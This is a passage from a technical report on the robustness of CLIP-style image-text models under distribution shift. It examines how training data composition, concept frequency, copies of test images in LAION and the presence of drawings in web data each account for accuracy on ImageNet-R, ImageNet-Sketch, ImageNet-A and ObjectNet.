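cos(θ₂, θ)ρ₂ / ( cos(θ₁, θ)ρ₁ ).

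The slope depends on what the training data contain and not on how many images there are.

Suppose collection A has a cosine of 0.8 with photographs and 0.4 with sketches, while collection B has 0.6 with both. If ρ, ρ₁, ρ₂ and ξ are 1 and n equals d, a classifier trained on A gets 79% of photographs and 66% of sketches right, and one trained on B gets 73% of both. With four times as many images, A's scores rise to 95% and 79%. It then recognises more sketches than the classifier trained on the smaller B, although its slope is lower, at 0.5 against 1. Volume can therefore make up for unsuitable images, but B with four times the images would score 88% on both tests. An equal mixture of A and B has cosines in the ratio 0.7 to 0.5, so its slope is about 0.71.

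The experiments used between a few million and 30 million pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger scale because OpenCLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's CLIP.

### Number of images, model size and training recipe

Accuracy itself still depends heavily on the number of images. In the experiment with Flickr captions, classifiers trained on 10% of the photographs scored 12.9% on ImageNet and 5.0% on ImageNet-R, against 48.7% and 21.6% for those trained on all of them. The gain from adding images also depends on the web collection. Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on LAION and CC-12M had similar effective robustness, but their errors fell at different rates as the training sets grew.

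The effect of model size is similar, but it depends on which part of the model grows. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained all 30 combinations of five image networks (10 to 352 million weights) and six text networks (3 to 145 million) on the same data. They averaged zero-shot results over 30 tasks, including ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. Once the text network was large enough, most of the improvement came from enlarging the image network. For most image networks, zero-shot performance fell when the text network grew past a certain size.

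Char and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to overfitting. When they penalised large weights more heavily in the text network alone, performance recovered and then passed its earlier best. On the larger of their two training sets, total size explained only about 31% of the variation between models, while a formula that used the sizes of both networks and a penalty for mismatch predicted results it had not been fitted to with an R² of 0.94. One model matched the standard ViT-B/16 version of CLIP with 55% fewer weights.

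Changes to the training recipe can also help the shifted sets more than ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues tested this while developing PE-core. They kept the 2.3 billion image-text pairs, the size of the model and the amount of computation fixed, and changed the recipe one step at a time:

| Change | ImageNet validation | Average of six ImageNet-type tests |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many pairs per training step | +0.6 | +1.1 |
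| Different optimiser, higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Final stage with 336-pixel images | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Extra encoding of each patch's position | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| New layer that combines the patches | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Together these steps added 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.0 on the average. Random crops, flips and brightness changes then added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Bolya and colleagues conclude that better training techniques can raise robustness, while ImageNet accuracy depends more on data.

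This need not contradict the finding that only the images matter, because the two studies measure different things. Bolya and colleagues report accuracy but do not fit a trend line. As the PE-core family showed, accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet rises faster than on ImageNet among strong models anyway. Part of the new recipe's gain, though a real improvement in recognition, may therefore be movement along CLIP's own trend line.

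### Models trained without captions

Self-supervised models offer another test of whether captions are needed, because they learn from images alone. DINOv3 nearly ties PE-core G under a linear probe, which implies that an image network can learn to handle sketches, toys and odd angles without captions.

The self-supervised models differ widely among themselves, and part of the reason appears to be their data. Siméoni and colleagues tested four:

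- Franca learned from openly available datasets.
- Web-DINO extended the approach of DINOv2 to about 7 billion weights without any selection of the images.
- DINOv2 has 1.1 billion weights and learned from web images that its developers had selected for similarity to existing datasets.
- DINOv3 learned mainly from images that its developers selected from a pool of 17 billion on Instagram.

Franca's image network is the same size as DINOv2's, but Franca trails by 2.5 points on ImageNet and by 25 on ImageNet-A, where it scores 56.5%. Web-DINO and DINOv3 are also about equal in size and 2.5 points apart on ImageNet, yet DINOv3 is 15 points ahead on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. DINOv2 has less than a sixth of Web-DINO's weights but scores 10 points higher on ImageNet-A and 3 points lower on ObjectNet. Size alone therefore doesn't explain these differences, but the four models also had different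 training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

### Selecting images to match ImageNet

Siméoni and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by training the same model on each of four versions of their data, for a shorter time. The "raw" version is an unselected sample of the Instagram pool.

For the clustering version, they embedded all 17 billion images with DINOv2 and sorted them into 200 million groups of similar pictures, then sorted those groups into 8 million larger ones, and so on down to 25,000. They drew evenly from the groups to get 1.7 billion images, so that common kinds of picture would not crowd out the others. For the retrieval version, they started from "seed" datasets that cover subjects relevant to later tests and kept the web images most similar to the seed images. The final mixture combines both versions with public datasets, including ImageNet.

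| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 (species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Retrieval | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 |
| Mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet, while clustering raised it by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on ObjectNet. This is probably because retrieval finds more pictures like the seeds. If a seed shows a chair standing in a room, its nearest neighbours on the web will mostly be chairs standing in rooms, which help little in recognizing a chair lying on its back.

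The mixture also gives ImageNet's own photographs a large weight. One training step in ten used only ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. With 4,096 images per step and a million steps, each of these photographs was used about 320 times on average, while the other images were used no more than about twice. The model saw no labels, but the probe is later trained on the same photographs. This probably raises DINOv3's probe accuracy on ImageNet above what its general ability would give. It should help less with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, since ImageNet contains few drawings.

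Training data for image-text models is usually selected by caption. Bolya and colleagues chose their 2.3 billion pairs with the method of MetaCLIP, an open project that follows OpenAI's procedure for CLIP. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues drew up a list of 500,000 search terms from Wikipedia and WordNet, looked for pairs whose text contained one of the terms, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. By limiting popular terms, the cap gives rarer ones a larger share of the collection.

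ImageNet's class names also come from WordNet, so a list built this way contains the classes that the four test sets draw on. That favours tests derived from ImageNet over tests of objects not on the list. It doesn't favour ordinary photographs over other styles, though, because captions such as "origami goldfish" and "my new goldfish" match the same term. Caption-based selection may therefore help on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in a way that retrieval from photographs would not.

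LAION's developers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compute the similarity of each image and its text, and removed every pair below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in the simple model above, filtering with a more robust classifier moves the slope of the new classifier toward that of the filter. They think this may explain why models trained on LAION match the original CLIP. The explanation is only partial, since nobody had shown that a model trained on the unfiltered web pages would be less robust than CLIP.

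### How often a concept appears

Selecting images by search term changes how many pictures of each thing a model sees, and that number predicts what it can recognise. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts, mostly class names, from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining sets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. Requiring both matters because captions often don't match their pictures. In YFCC-15M, the image and caption shared no concept in 36% of pairs, compared with 5% in LAION-400M.

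Across ten CLIP models, average accuracy on a concept c rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

accuracy(c) ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f(c)

If b were 10 points, accuracy on a concept that appears 1,000 times in the pretraining data would rise by 10 points at 10,000 appearances and by 20 points at 100,000. Udandarao and colleagues call this an exponential need for data and consider "zero-shot" a misleading name for what the models do.

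Concepts that appear often are also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell substantially, but the linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with generated captions, which had a quite different mix of concepts.

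Under this formula, doubling a whole web collection doubles f for every concept, so each gains the same b · log₁₀ 2, or 3 points in the example. A class with 50 pictures stays 40 points behind one with 500,000, however often the collection doubles. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the concepts they counted appear at almost negligible rates. The same concepts tend to be rare in every collection, so adding another web crawl would probably not fill the gaps.

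The "Let It Wag!" test has 130,000 hand-checked pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, with each extra point on ImageNet going with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts. Rarity may not be the only reason for the low scores, since a wormsnake is also hard to tell from other small snakes.

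Experiments that change how often a model sees a concept give better evidence of cause. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that shows a model pictures of rare concepts more often during training on LAION-400M. The model beat the RECLIP baseline on ImageNet's rare classes after seeing half as many samples, and lost almost no accuracy on the common ones. The results also show that the logarithmic trend is only an average, because some classes with many training pictures still score poorly.

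High scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are weak evidence of accuracy on rare objects, because the datasets' makers favoured classes that are probably common in web collections.

ObjectNet and ImageNet-R consist largely of unusual combinations of common things, and two studies from 2025 reach somewhat different conclusions about such combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs of object combinations absent from their pretraining data. How often the separate objects appeared in that data predicted how well the models did, so a model can handle a new combination if it has often seen the parts. The method counts only tangible objects, because styles are harder to annotate, so the result may not extend to combinations of an object and a style, such as an origami lighthouse.

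*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) finds that the combination itself matters. Its experiment used generated images that pair an ImageNet class with another concept, including pairs that never occur together in LAION-400M. It measured how much more often two concepts x and y occur together than chance would predict, with the quantity

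PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where p is the share of captions that contain the concept or the pair. CLIP's accuracy rose with this measure almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. Larger models gained little on the unusual pairs. The images are artificial, so real photographs might give a weaker result. If the pattern holds for styles as well as objects, a model will recognise an origami lighthouse more reliably when its training data contain other origami lighthouses, and not just many lighthouses and many pieces of origami.

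## Copies of test images in the training data

Except for ObjectNet, the test sets come from the web, like the training data of CLIP and its successors. Some test images are therefore probably in the training data, and a model could label those correctly just by having memorized the image and its caption.

The problem predates CLIP. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) finds that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two widely used sets of small images, have near-duplicates in the corresponding training set. A near-duplicate shows the same picture as the test image, apart from small crops, shifts or edits.

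### Searching LAION-400M

A search for identical files would miss a picture that someone had resized or recompressed before posting it again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compare embeddings instead. They pass every test image t and every training image x through the image network f of a CLIP model (ViT-B/16+) and compute the similarity

s(t, x) = cos( f(t), f(x) )

Identical images have a similarity of 1. The measure reflects both subject and style, so a sketch of a goldfish is usually closer to another sketch of a goldfish than to a photograph of one. The researchers count a test image as copied if its similarity to any training image is above 0.95. They searched the 377 million LAION-400M images they could still download.

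*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), a study of OpenCLIP models, includes a different search of LAION-400M. The search computes a perceptual hash for each picture, a short code based on its coarse pattern of light and dark that usually stays the same after resizing or slight blurring. A test image counts as copied if its code also occurs in LAION-400M.

| Test set | Images | Copied in ImageNet's training set (embeddings) | Copied in LAION-400M (embeddings) | Share copied in LAION-400M (embeddings) | Share copied in LAION-400M (hash) |
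|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 | 0.14% | 1.02% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 3.05% | 5.15% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 | 0.99% | 3.80% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 | 0.07% | 0.40% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |

Both searches found the most copies for ImageNet-Sketch. The same clip art often appears on many sites. One drawing on the web may also match several test images, because ImageNet-Sketch includes flipped and rotated copies.

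The hash search found more matches for every test set, but some of them are false. Most of the false matches had a uniform background, as many sketches do. The 0.10% found for ObjectNet may be false matches too.

The counts depend heavily on the method. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION-400M with a smaller CLIP model and also set the similarity threshold at 0.95. They found matches for 4.64% of ImageNet's held-out photographs, about 33 times the share in the table. Many of their near-identical pairs show the same object in a different pose and would not count as copies under a stricter definition. Two images that score 0.95 are evidently more alike under some models than under others.

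### The most that copies could add

Even a rough count limits how much copies can matter. Let d be the share of test images with a copy in the training data, a_copy the model's accuracy on those images, and a_rest its accuracy on the others. Then

accuracy = (1 − d) · a_rest + d · a_copy

Suppose the model gets every copied image right, but only because it has memorised them. If the developers deleted the copies from the training data and trained again, accuracy on those images (a_copy) would fall from 100% to zero, and accuracy on the rest (a_rest) would stay the same. Overall accuracy would drop by d, the share of test images that had copies. For ImageNet-Sketch, d is 1,553 / 50,889, or about 3 percentage points.

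A CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image network, trained on LAION-400M, scores 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, or about 25,130 correct sketches. If it classified all 1,553 copies correctly only because it had memorised them, it would otherwise score 46.3%. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 27.6%, so memorised copies could explain at most about 3 points of the 22-point gap. The limit is 1 point on ImageNet-R, less than a tenth of a point on ImageNet-A and zero on ObjectNet. Using the hash counts raises it to about 5 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 4 on ImageNet-R.

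The actual effect is probably much smaller, because a model that has never seen a particular sketch may still recognise what it shows. *Reproducible scaling laws* tests this by removing the images with matching hashes from the test sets and scoring an OpenCLIP model (ViT-H/14) again. Its accuracy went from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. From these numbers, the formula gives an accuracy of about 92% on the copied renditions and 66% on the copied sketches, so the model did hardly better on them than on the rest. However, this model was trained on LAION-2B, a larger collection gathered separately, so the cleaned test sets may still contain images that are copied in LAION-2B but not in LAION-400M.

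The limit also assumes that the search found nearly all the copies. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data, compares two detectors on a public copy-detection challenge. With thresholds set so that 90% of matches were correct, a CLIP model found only 2% of the copies, while a network built for copy detection found 80%. CLIP can't have missed that large a share of the copied sketches, because 1,553 matches would then imply some 70,000 copied sketches, more than the whole test set contains. Copies on the web are probably less heavily edited than those in the challenge. Ramos and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.95, their CLIP detector caught every unedited copy but only 16% of copies they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. If the search found only 16% of the copied sketches, the true share would be 19%, and the limit would no longer rule out much.

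### Accuracy on copied and similar images

Another way to look for memorisation is to check whether models do better on test images with close matches in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped the sketches by their similarity to the nearest LAION picture. The CLIP model correctly labelled 35% of sketches with no similar training picture (similarity of about 0.38) and up to 69% of near-copies. ImageNet-R and the ordinary validation photographs showed the same pattern.

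If these figures are right, copies still have only a small effect on accuracy. Leaving out the 3% of sketches with copies, on which the model scores 69%, would lower its accuracy by only about 0.6 points, from 49.4% to 48.8%. The model also gets almost a third of the near-copies wrong, so having a near-copy in the training data doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Higher accuracy on test images that resemble training images doesn't show that the resemblance causes it. A clear, typical drawing of a popular object is easy to label and likely to have many similar drawings on the web, while an odd drawing of a rare object is hard to label and has few. A model would be more accurate on the first kind even if it never memorised anything.

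Ramos and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet's validation photographs with an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION. They separated "hard" leakage (identical pictures, with a similarity of at least 0.98) from "soft" leakage (nearly identical ones, between 0.95 and 0.98). The model scored 54.2% on all 50,000 photographs, 60.2% on 271 with hard leakage and 67.7% on 2,281 with soft leakage. It scored about 54% and 55% on random samples of the same sizes.

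They take this as strong evidence that leaked images help the model. But if memorization were the main cause, the identical pictures should have gained the most, and they gained less than half as much as the similar ones. With a sample of 271, chance may have played a part. The total effect is small either way, since leaving out the soft matches lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 points.

Copies can also lower accuracy. Ramos and colleagues found 789 validation photographs that also appear in ImageNet's training set, and in 778 cases the two copies have different labels. A ResNet-50 got 30% of the 789 right, compared with 80% of all validation photographs. Memorising the training labels would produce this result, although photographs that people label in two different ways are probably hard anyway.

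Google's *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) contains similar evidence. A large ResNet trained on ImageNet scored 80.3% on the validation set, and 81.3% after the researchers removed 879 near-duplicates from the set. These scores imply an accuracy of roughly 25% on the near-duplicates. A web collection has captions instead of labels, so a copied picture helps a model like CLIP only if its caption describes what the picture shows.

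### Removing similar images and retraining

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the cause directly by deleting training images and retraining CLIP. To make the many training runs feasible, they first halved LAION-400M by removing images that were very similar to one another. Training on the remaining set of about 200 million images (LAION-200M) lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by less than a percentage point.

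They then removed 50, 100 or 150 million pictures in three ways: at random, starting with those most similar to a test set, or starting with those least similar to it. Removing the most similar pictures lowered accuracy much faster than random removal. To check whether those pictures were just the best in the collection, with clear photographs and accurate captions, they tested the same models on handwritten digits and house numbers. In several cases, removing the pictures closest to ImageNet-Sketch or the ImageNet validation set raised accuracy on digits, so these pictures help with ImageNet-like tests but not with everything.

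Removing 50 million pictures takes away far more than copies, however. For a more precise test, the researchers asked how close ImageNet's own training photographs come to each test image, and deleted only the web pictures that come closer. If D is a training set and t a test image, the similarity to its nearest neighbour is

s(t, D) = max over x in D of s(t, x)

The list of these values for a whole test set is what they call the similarity gap of D. They deleted a web picture x whenever

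s(t, x) > s(t, ImageNet)

for at least one test image t. Suppose the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.60. A cropped copy of the sketch at 0.97 goes, and so does a different lighthouse drawing at 0.82. A photograph of a lighthouse at 0.55 stays. After the deletions, no web picture is closer to the sketch than ImageNet's closest photograph. The researchers also added ImageNet's training photographs to the collection, with captions such as "a photo of a lighthouse", so that the similarity gaps match exactly.

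This method also removes most of the edited copies that the 0.95 threshold misses. For example, it removes an altered copy with a similarity of 0.80 unless ImageNet has an image closer to the test image.

The team trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image network from scratch on each pruned collection. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

| Pruned against | Images removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
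|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 23.4 | 69.5 | 46.9 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 68.9 | 23.0 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 44.4 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.8 | 22.7 | 72.8 | 50.1 | 43.7 |
| All four, ImageNet validation and ImageNetV2 | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 |

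Pruning the training data against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, and pruning against ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. Each also lowered accuracy on the other set, which makes sense because both contain line drawings. Accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet hardly changed. ObjectNet accuracy changed by up to about a point even when the removed images were largely unrelated to it, so differences of that size are probably noise.

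The loss on ImageNet-Sketch is larger than the 3 points that copies could explain, because the pruning removed about 164 pictures for every test sketch, and most of these were not copies. Training on other drawings of the same objects evidently helps too. Still, the pruning reduced CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch only from about 36 points to the 31 calculated earlier, so the closest pictures account for about a seventh of it.

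ImageNet-A and ObjectNet lost so little because LAION is hardly closer to them than ImageNet is. The nearest neighbour was in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet's training set for about 98% of ImageNet-Sketch images and 88% of ImageNet-R images, but only 47% of ImageNet-A images.

The researchers repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's photographs. Accuracy fell from 48.6% to 43.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.6% to 68.3% on ImageNet-R, much as before. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell by 2 points when they pruned against it, but it fell just as much when they pruned against the ImageNet validation set, so the drop is weak evidence that similar pictures had raised accuracy.

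### What the pruning leaves in place

Pruning matches how similar the nearest training picture is to a test image, but not how many training pictures are almost as similar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the training pictures whose similarity to a test image was more than 90% of the cut-off. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION collection had 8.9 million such pictures and ImageNet had 131,000. For ObjectNet, the pruned collection had 1.6 million and ImageNet had 52,000. The researchers expect these moderately similar pictures to account for much of CLIP's performance.

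The collection pruned against all the test sets still contains many drawings and paintings of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that renditions make up at least 6.4% of it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing pictures close to the test images, but not the effect of removing all sketches.

The similarity measure comes from a CLIP model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked it against a larger CLIP model by comparing the two models' similarities between ImageNet's training photographs and each test set. The rank correlation ranged from 0.80 on ObjectNet to 0.93 on the ImageNet validation set. The choice between these two models therefore matters little, but both may fail to detect the same kinds of resemblance because both are CLIP models.

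The team also trained only one architecture, ViT-B/32, which scores about 23% on ImageNet-A. Much larger networks might memorise more of their training data, and the experiment can't show whether training images similar to the test images matter more for a model that scores above 90%.

### A core set of 100 million images

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pictures least similar to the test images from LAION-200M, accuracy stayed stable until half the collection was gone. This suggested that training on a much smaller collection could give the same accuracy on these tests, so they built one by keeping the 100 million pictures closest to six test sets: the four in this report, the ImageNet validation set and ImageNetV2. The last row of the table shows a collection of the same size made with SemDeDup, which removes pictures with similar content without using any test set.

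| Training images | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 62.9 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| LAION-200M | 62.1 | 21.7 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 44.8 |
| 100 million closest to the test sets | 62.8 | 21.6 | 72.3 | 49.2 | 43.6 |
| 100 million left by SemDeDup | 52.2 | 16.7 | 67.1 | 41.7 | 39.6 |

Training on the core set, which has a quarter of the images, gives accuracy on every test within about a point of training on the full collection. The other 300 million images add almost nothing on these tests, though they may help with other tasks.

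The core set is selected using the test images, so it is a research tool and not a fair way to build a model. Its creators say it should not replace methods that don't use those images. DataComp lets competitors filter training data using the names of the test classes, but forbids any method that depends on the test images.

### How developers deal with test images

Developers can remove copies from the training set before training or from the test set afterwards. The BiT researchers did both with Google's JFT-300M. Before training their main model, they deleted every picture that nearly duplicated an image in any of their test sets, fewer than 50,000 in all. The model performed about as well as one trained on the full collection. They also tested the model trained on the full collection after removing 6,470 near-duplicates, about 13% of the photographs, from ImageNet's validation set. Its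 accuracy changed from 87.8% to 87.9%. Their test sets did not include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

DataComp's developers removed test images from their pool of web pictures before releasing it. They used the copy-detection network described above, with a low threshold to catch as many copies as possible. It flagged about 2.8% of the 16.8 billion downloaded samples, or some 470 million pictures. All the evaluation sets together hold only about 700,000 images, so although some test images surely appear on the web many times, most of the flagged pictures are probably not copies.

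*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) supports this, using the same network and threshold to check three public web collections against 25,417 images used to test the matching of pictures with long captions. The network flagged 1,195 pairs. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed only 15 copied test images, and removing them changed no model's average score by more than 0.02 points. At this scale, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes produces many false matches, because nearly every pair it examines contains different pictures. Automatic removal therefore also deletes pictures that merely resemble the test images, making it a mild version of the similarity pruning described above.

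Some developers of models that answer questions about images delete flagged pictures from their training data, and others keep them. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes the 0.19% of training documents that overlap with any of 62 tests. Most of these documents match tests that draw on the same image sources as common training sets. *FineVision* (2025) describes an open training collection that was searched for pictures similar to those in 66 tests. The released version keeps the matches, because similarity alone doesn't prove that a picture is a copy.

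A test set can influence a model even after copies of its images are removed from the training data. Radford and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that they repeatedly checked results on full validation sets while developing CLIP. Choosing the settings that score highest on a test fits the model slightly to that test, even if the model never trains on its images.

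### Larger and private collections

Most of the evidence on the four test sets comes from LAION-400M, but the strongest models were trained on larger collections. PE-core G was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and BASIC on 6.6 billion. A test image is more likely to appear in a larger collection, which may also contain many copies of the same picture. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) found that roughly 700 million of the collection's two billion images are duplicates. They did not count test images, but they used their data to find more pictures that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION, had reproduced exactly.

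Outsiders can't search the private training sets behind BASIC, ALIGN and the original CLIP. Ramos and colleagues report that OpenAI's own check for CLIP found overlaps of up to 21.5% with some test sets, but none with ObjectNet, whose images were newer than the training data. They argue that independent researchers should do these checks, because the models' developers have done most of them so far.

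The formula for the limit can at least show how much copying a high score would require. Suppose a model correctly labels every image it has memorised and, like a ResNet-101, 4.5% of ImageNet-A without copies. To reach PE-core G's 92.6%, it would need to have memorised about 92% of the test set. The searches of LAION-400M found copies of 0.07% and 0.4% of test images. Even if PE-core's training data contained many times more copies, they would explain only a small part of the rise.

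## What happens when renditions are removed from the training data

Removing the pictures closest to the test images from LAION lowered CLIP's accuracy by only about five points on ImageNet-Sketch and three on ImageNet-R. But training data can help without containing copies of test images. If a test set contains a cartoon of a lighthouse, thousands of cartoons of other lighthouses, teapots and goldfish in the training data can together teach a model what cartoons look like. Domain contamination is the presence in training data of many images of the test set's kind, whether or not any of them is a copy.

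Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the effect of renditions by training CLIP on a dataset with all of them removed (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). Largely the same group had run the pruning experiment a year earlier and concluded that similarity to the test images could not explain most of CLIP's performance. The new results led them to dispute that conclusion.

### Sorting LAION by texture

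The researchers first defined renditions by their texture. A picture that preserves fine texture is natural, even if it is grainy, watermarked or has a fake background. A picture with flat or simplified texture is a rendition, which covers most sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled collages, pictures that consist mainly of text, and tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back as "ambiguous". ImageNet-R includes tattoos as renditions, so the two definitions differ slightly.

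One annotator labelled 19,000 randomly chosen images from LAION-200M, which has similar images removed, and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote agreed with the first annotator's label 93% of the time.

The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled pictures and kept two built on a CLIP model, one to find natural images and one to find renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the pictures it accepted in a validation set were classified correctly. At that threshold, the first found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the second only 35% of the renditions. The researchers accepted this because LAION is large enough to lose many usable pictures, and a few wrong pictures would do more harm than many missing ones.

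The result was two collections, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The classifiers also gave an estimate of how many renditions other collections contain:

| Collection | Images | Renditions, 98% threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M pruned against all test sets | 187.5 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |
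| ImageNet training set | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The pruned collection in the second row comes from the earlier experiment. Before pruning, it held nearly 16 million pictures that the strict classifier labels as renditions. About 12 million of them remained afterward because they were not close enough to any test image to be removed.

The true share of renditions in LAION is probably higher than either column shows. If the strict classifier finds only 35% to 41% of renditions, the 7.9% it flagged corresponds to a true share of about 20%. The annotator also found a higher share, labeling 4,978 of the 19,000 pictures (26%) as renditions.

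### Training CLIP on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch on LAION-Natural. For comparison, they trained the same model on two versions of LAION-Natural with 13 or 16 million images replaced by renditions, and on a random sample of LAION-200M. All four training sets have 57 million images.

The models were tested on 12 sets. The five natural ones are the ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs from DomainNet, a collection of 345 object classes in six styles. The seven rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy.

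| Training images | Natural sets | Rendition sets | Natural sets, cleaned | Rendition sets, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million swapped for renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Swapping 13 million photographs for renditions nearly doubled accuracy on the rendition sets and left accuracy on the natural sets about the same.

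The last two columns use test sets that the researchers cleaned with their two classifiers, because the originals mix renditions with natural images. Of the 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch pictures they labelled by hand, 49 were natural. In the ImageNet-R sample, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. Cleaning cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored four points lower on the cleaned rendition sets, partly because cleaning removed photographs it had classified correctly. The strict classifier also keeps the most obviously drawn pictures, which are probably the hardest for a model trained only on photographs.

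Similarity pruning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only about a tenth, whereas training on photographs alone lowers average accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets by more than half, from 39.6% to 17.8%. The tests differ, but the large contrast suggests that most of the benefit comes from the millions of drawings that pruning left in place.

The team repeated the comparison with 16, 30 and 45 million images. At each size they divided the accuracy of the photograph-only model by that of a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. The ratio was about 0.4 on most of the cleaned rendition sets and about 1 or higher on the natural sets, and it hardly changed with the number of training images.

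The models trained on LAION-Natural also have less effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than other CLIP models, lying much closer to the line of ResNets trained on ImageNet. To check that ImageNet's own few renditions had not raised that line, the researchers trained ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet pictures that their classifier accepted as natural. These networks did about as well as ordinary ResNet-50s on every test.

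### ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 was the same with and without renditions in its training data. Its advantage over ImageNet-trained networks on these sets therefore comes from something else, which is unsurprising because all three consist of photographs.

The result does not rule out other kinds of contamination. The web has many snapshots with small objects, cluttered rooms and strange camera angles, and LAION-Natural keeps the ones that are in LAION. An equivalent test for ObjectNet would have to remove every photograph of an object in an odd position. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of image if people can label a small sample reliably, but they also expect some shifts to be hard to define. An unusual viewpoint is probably harder to label consistently than a flat texture.

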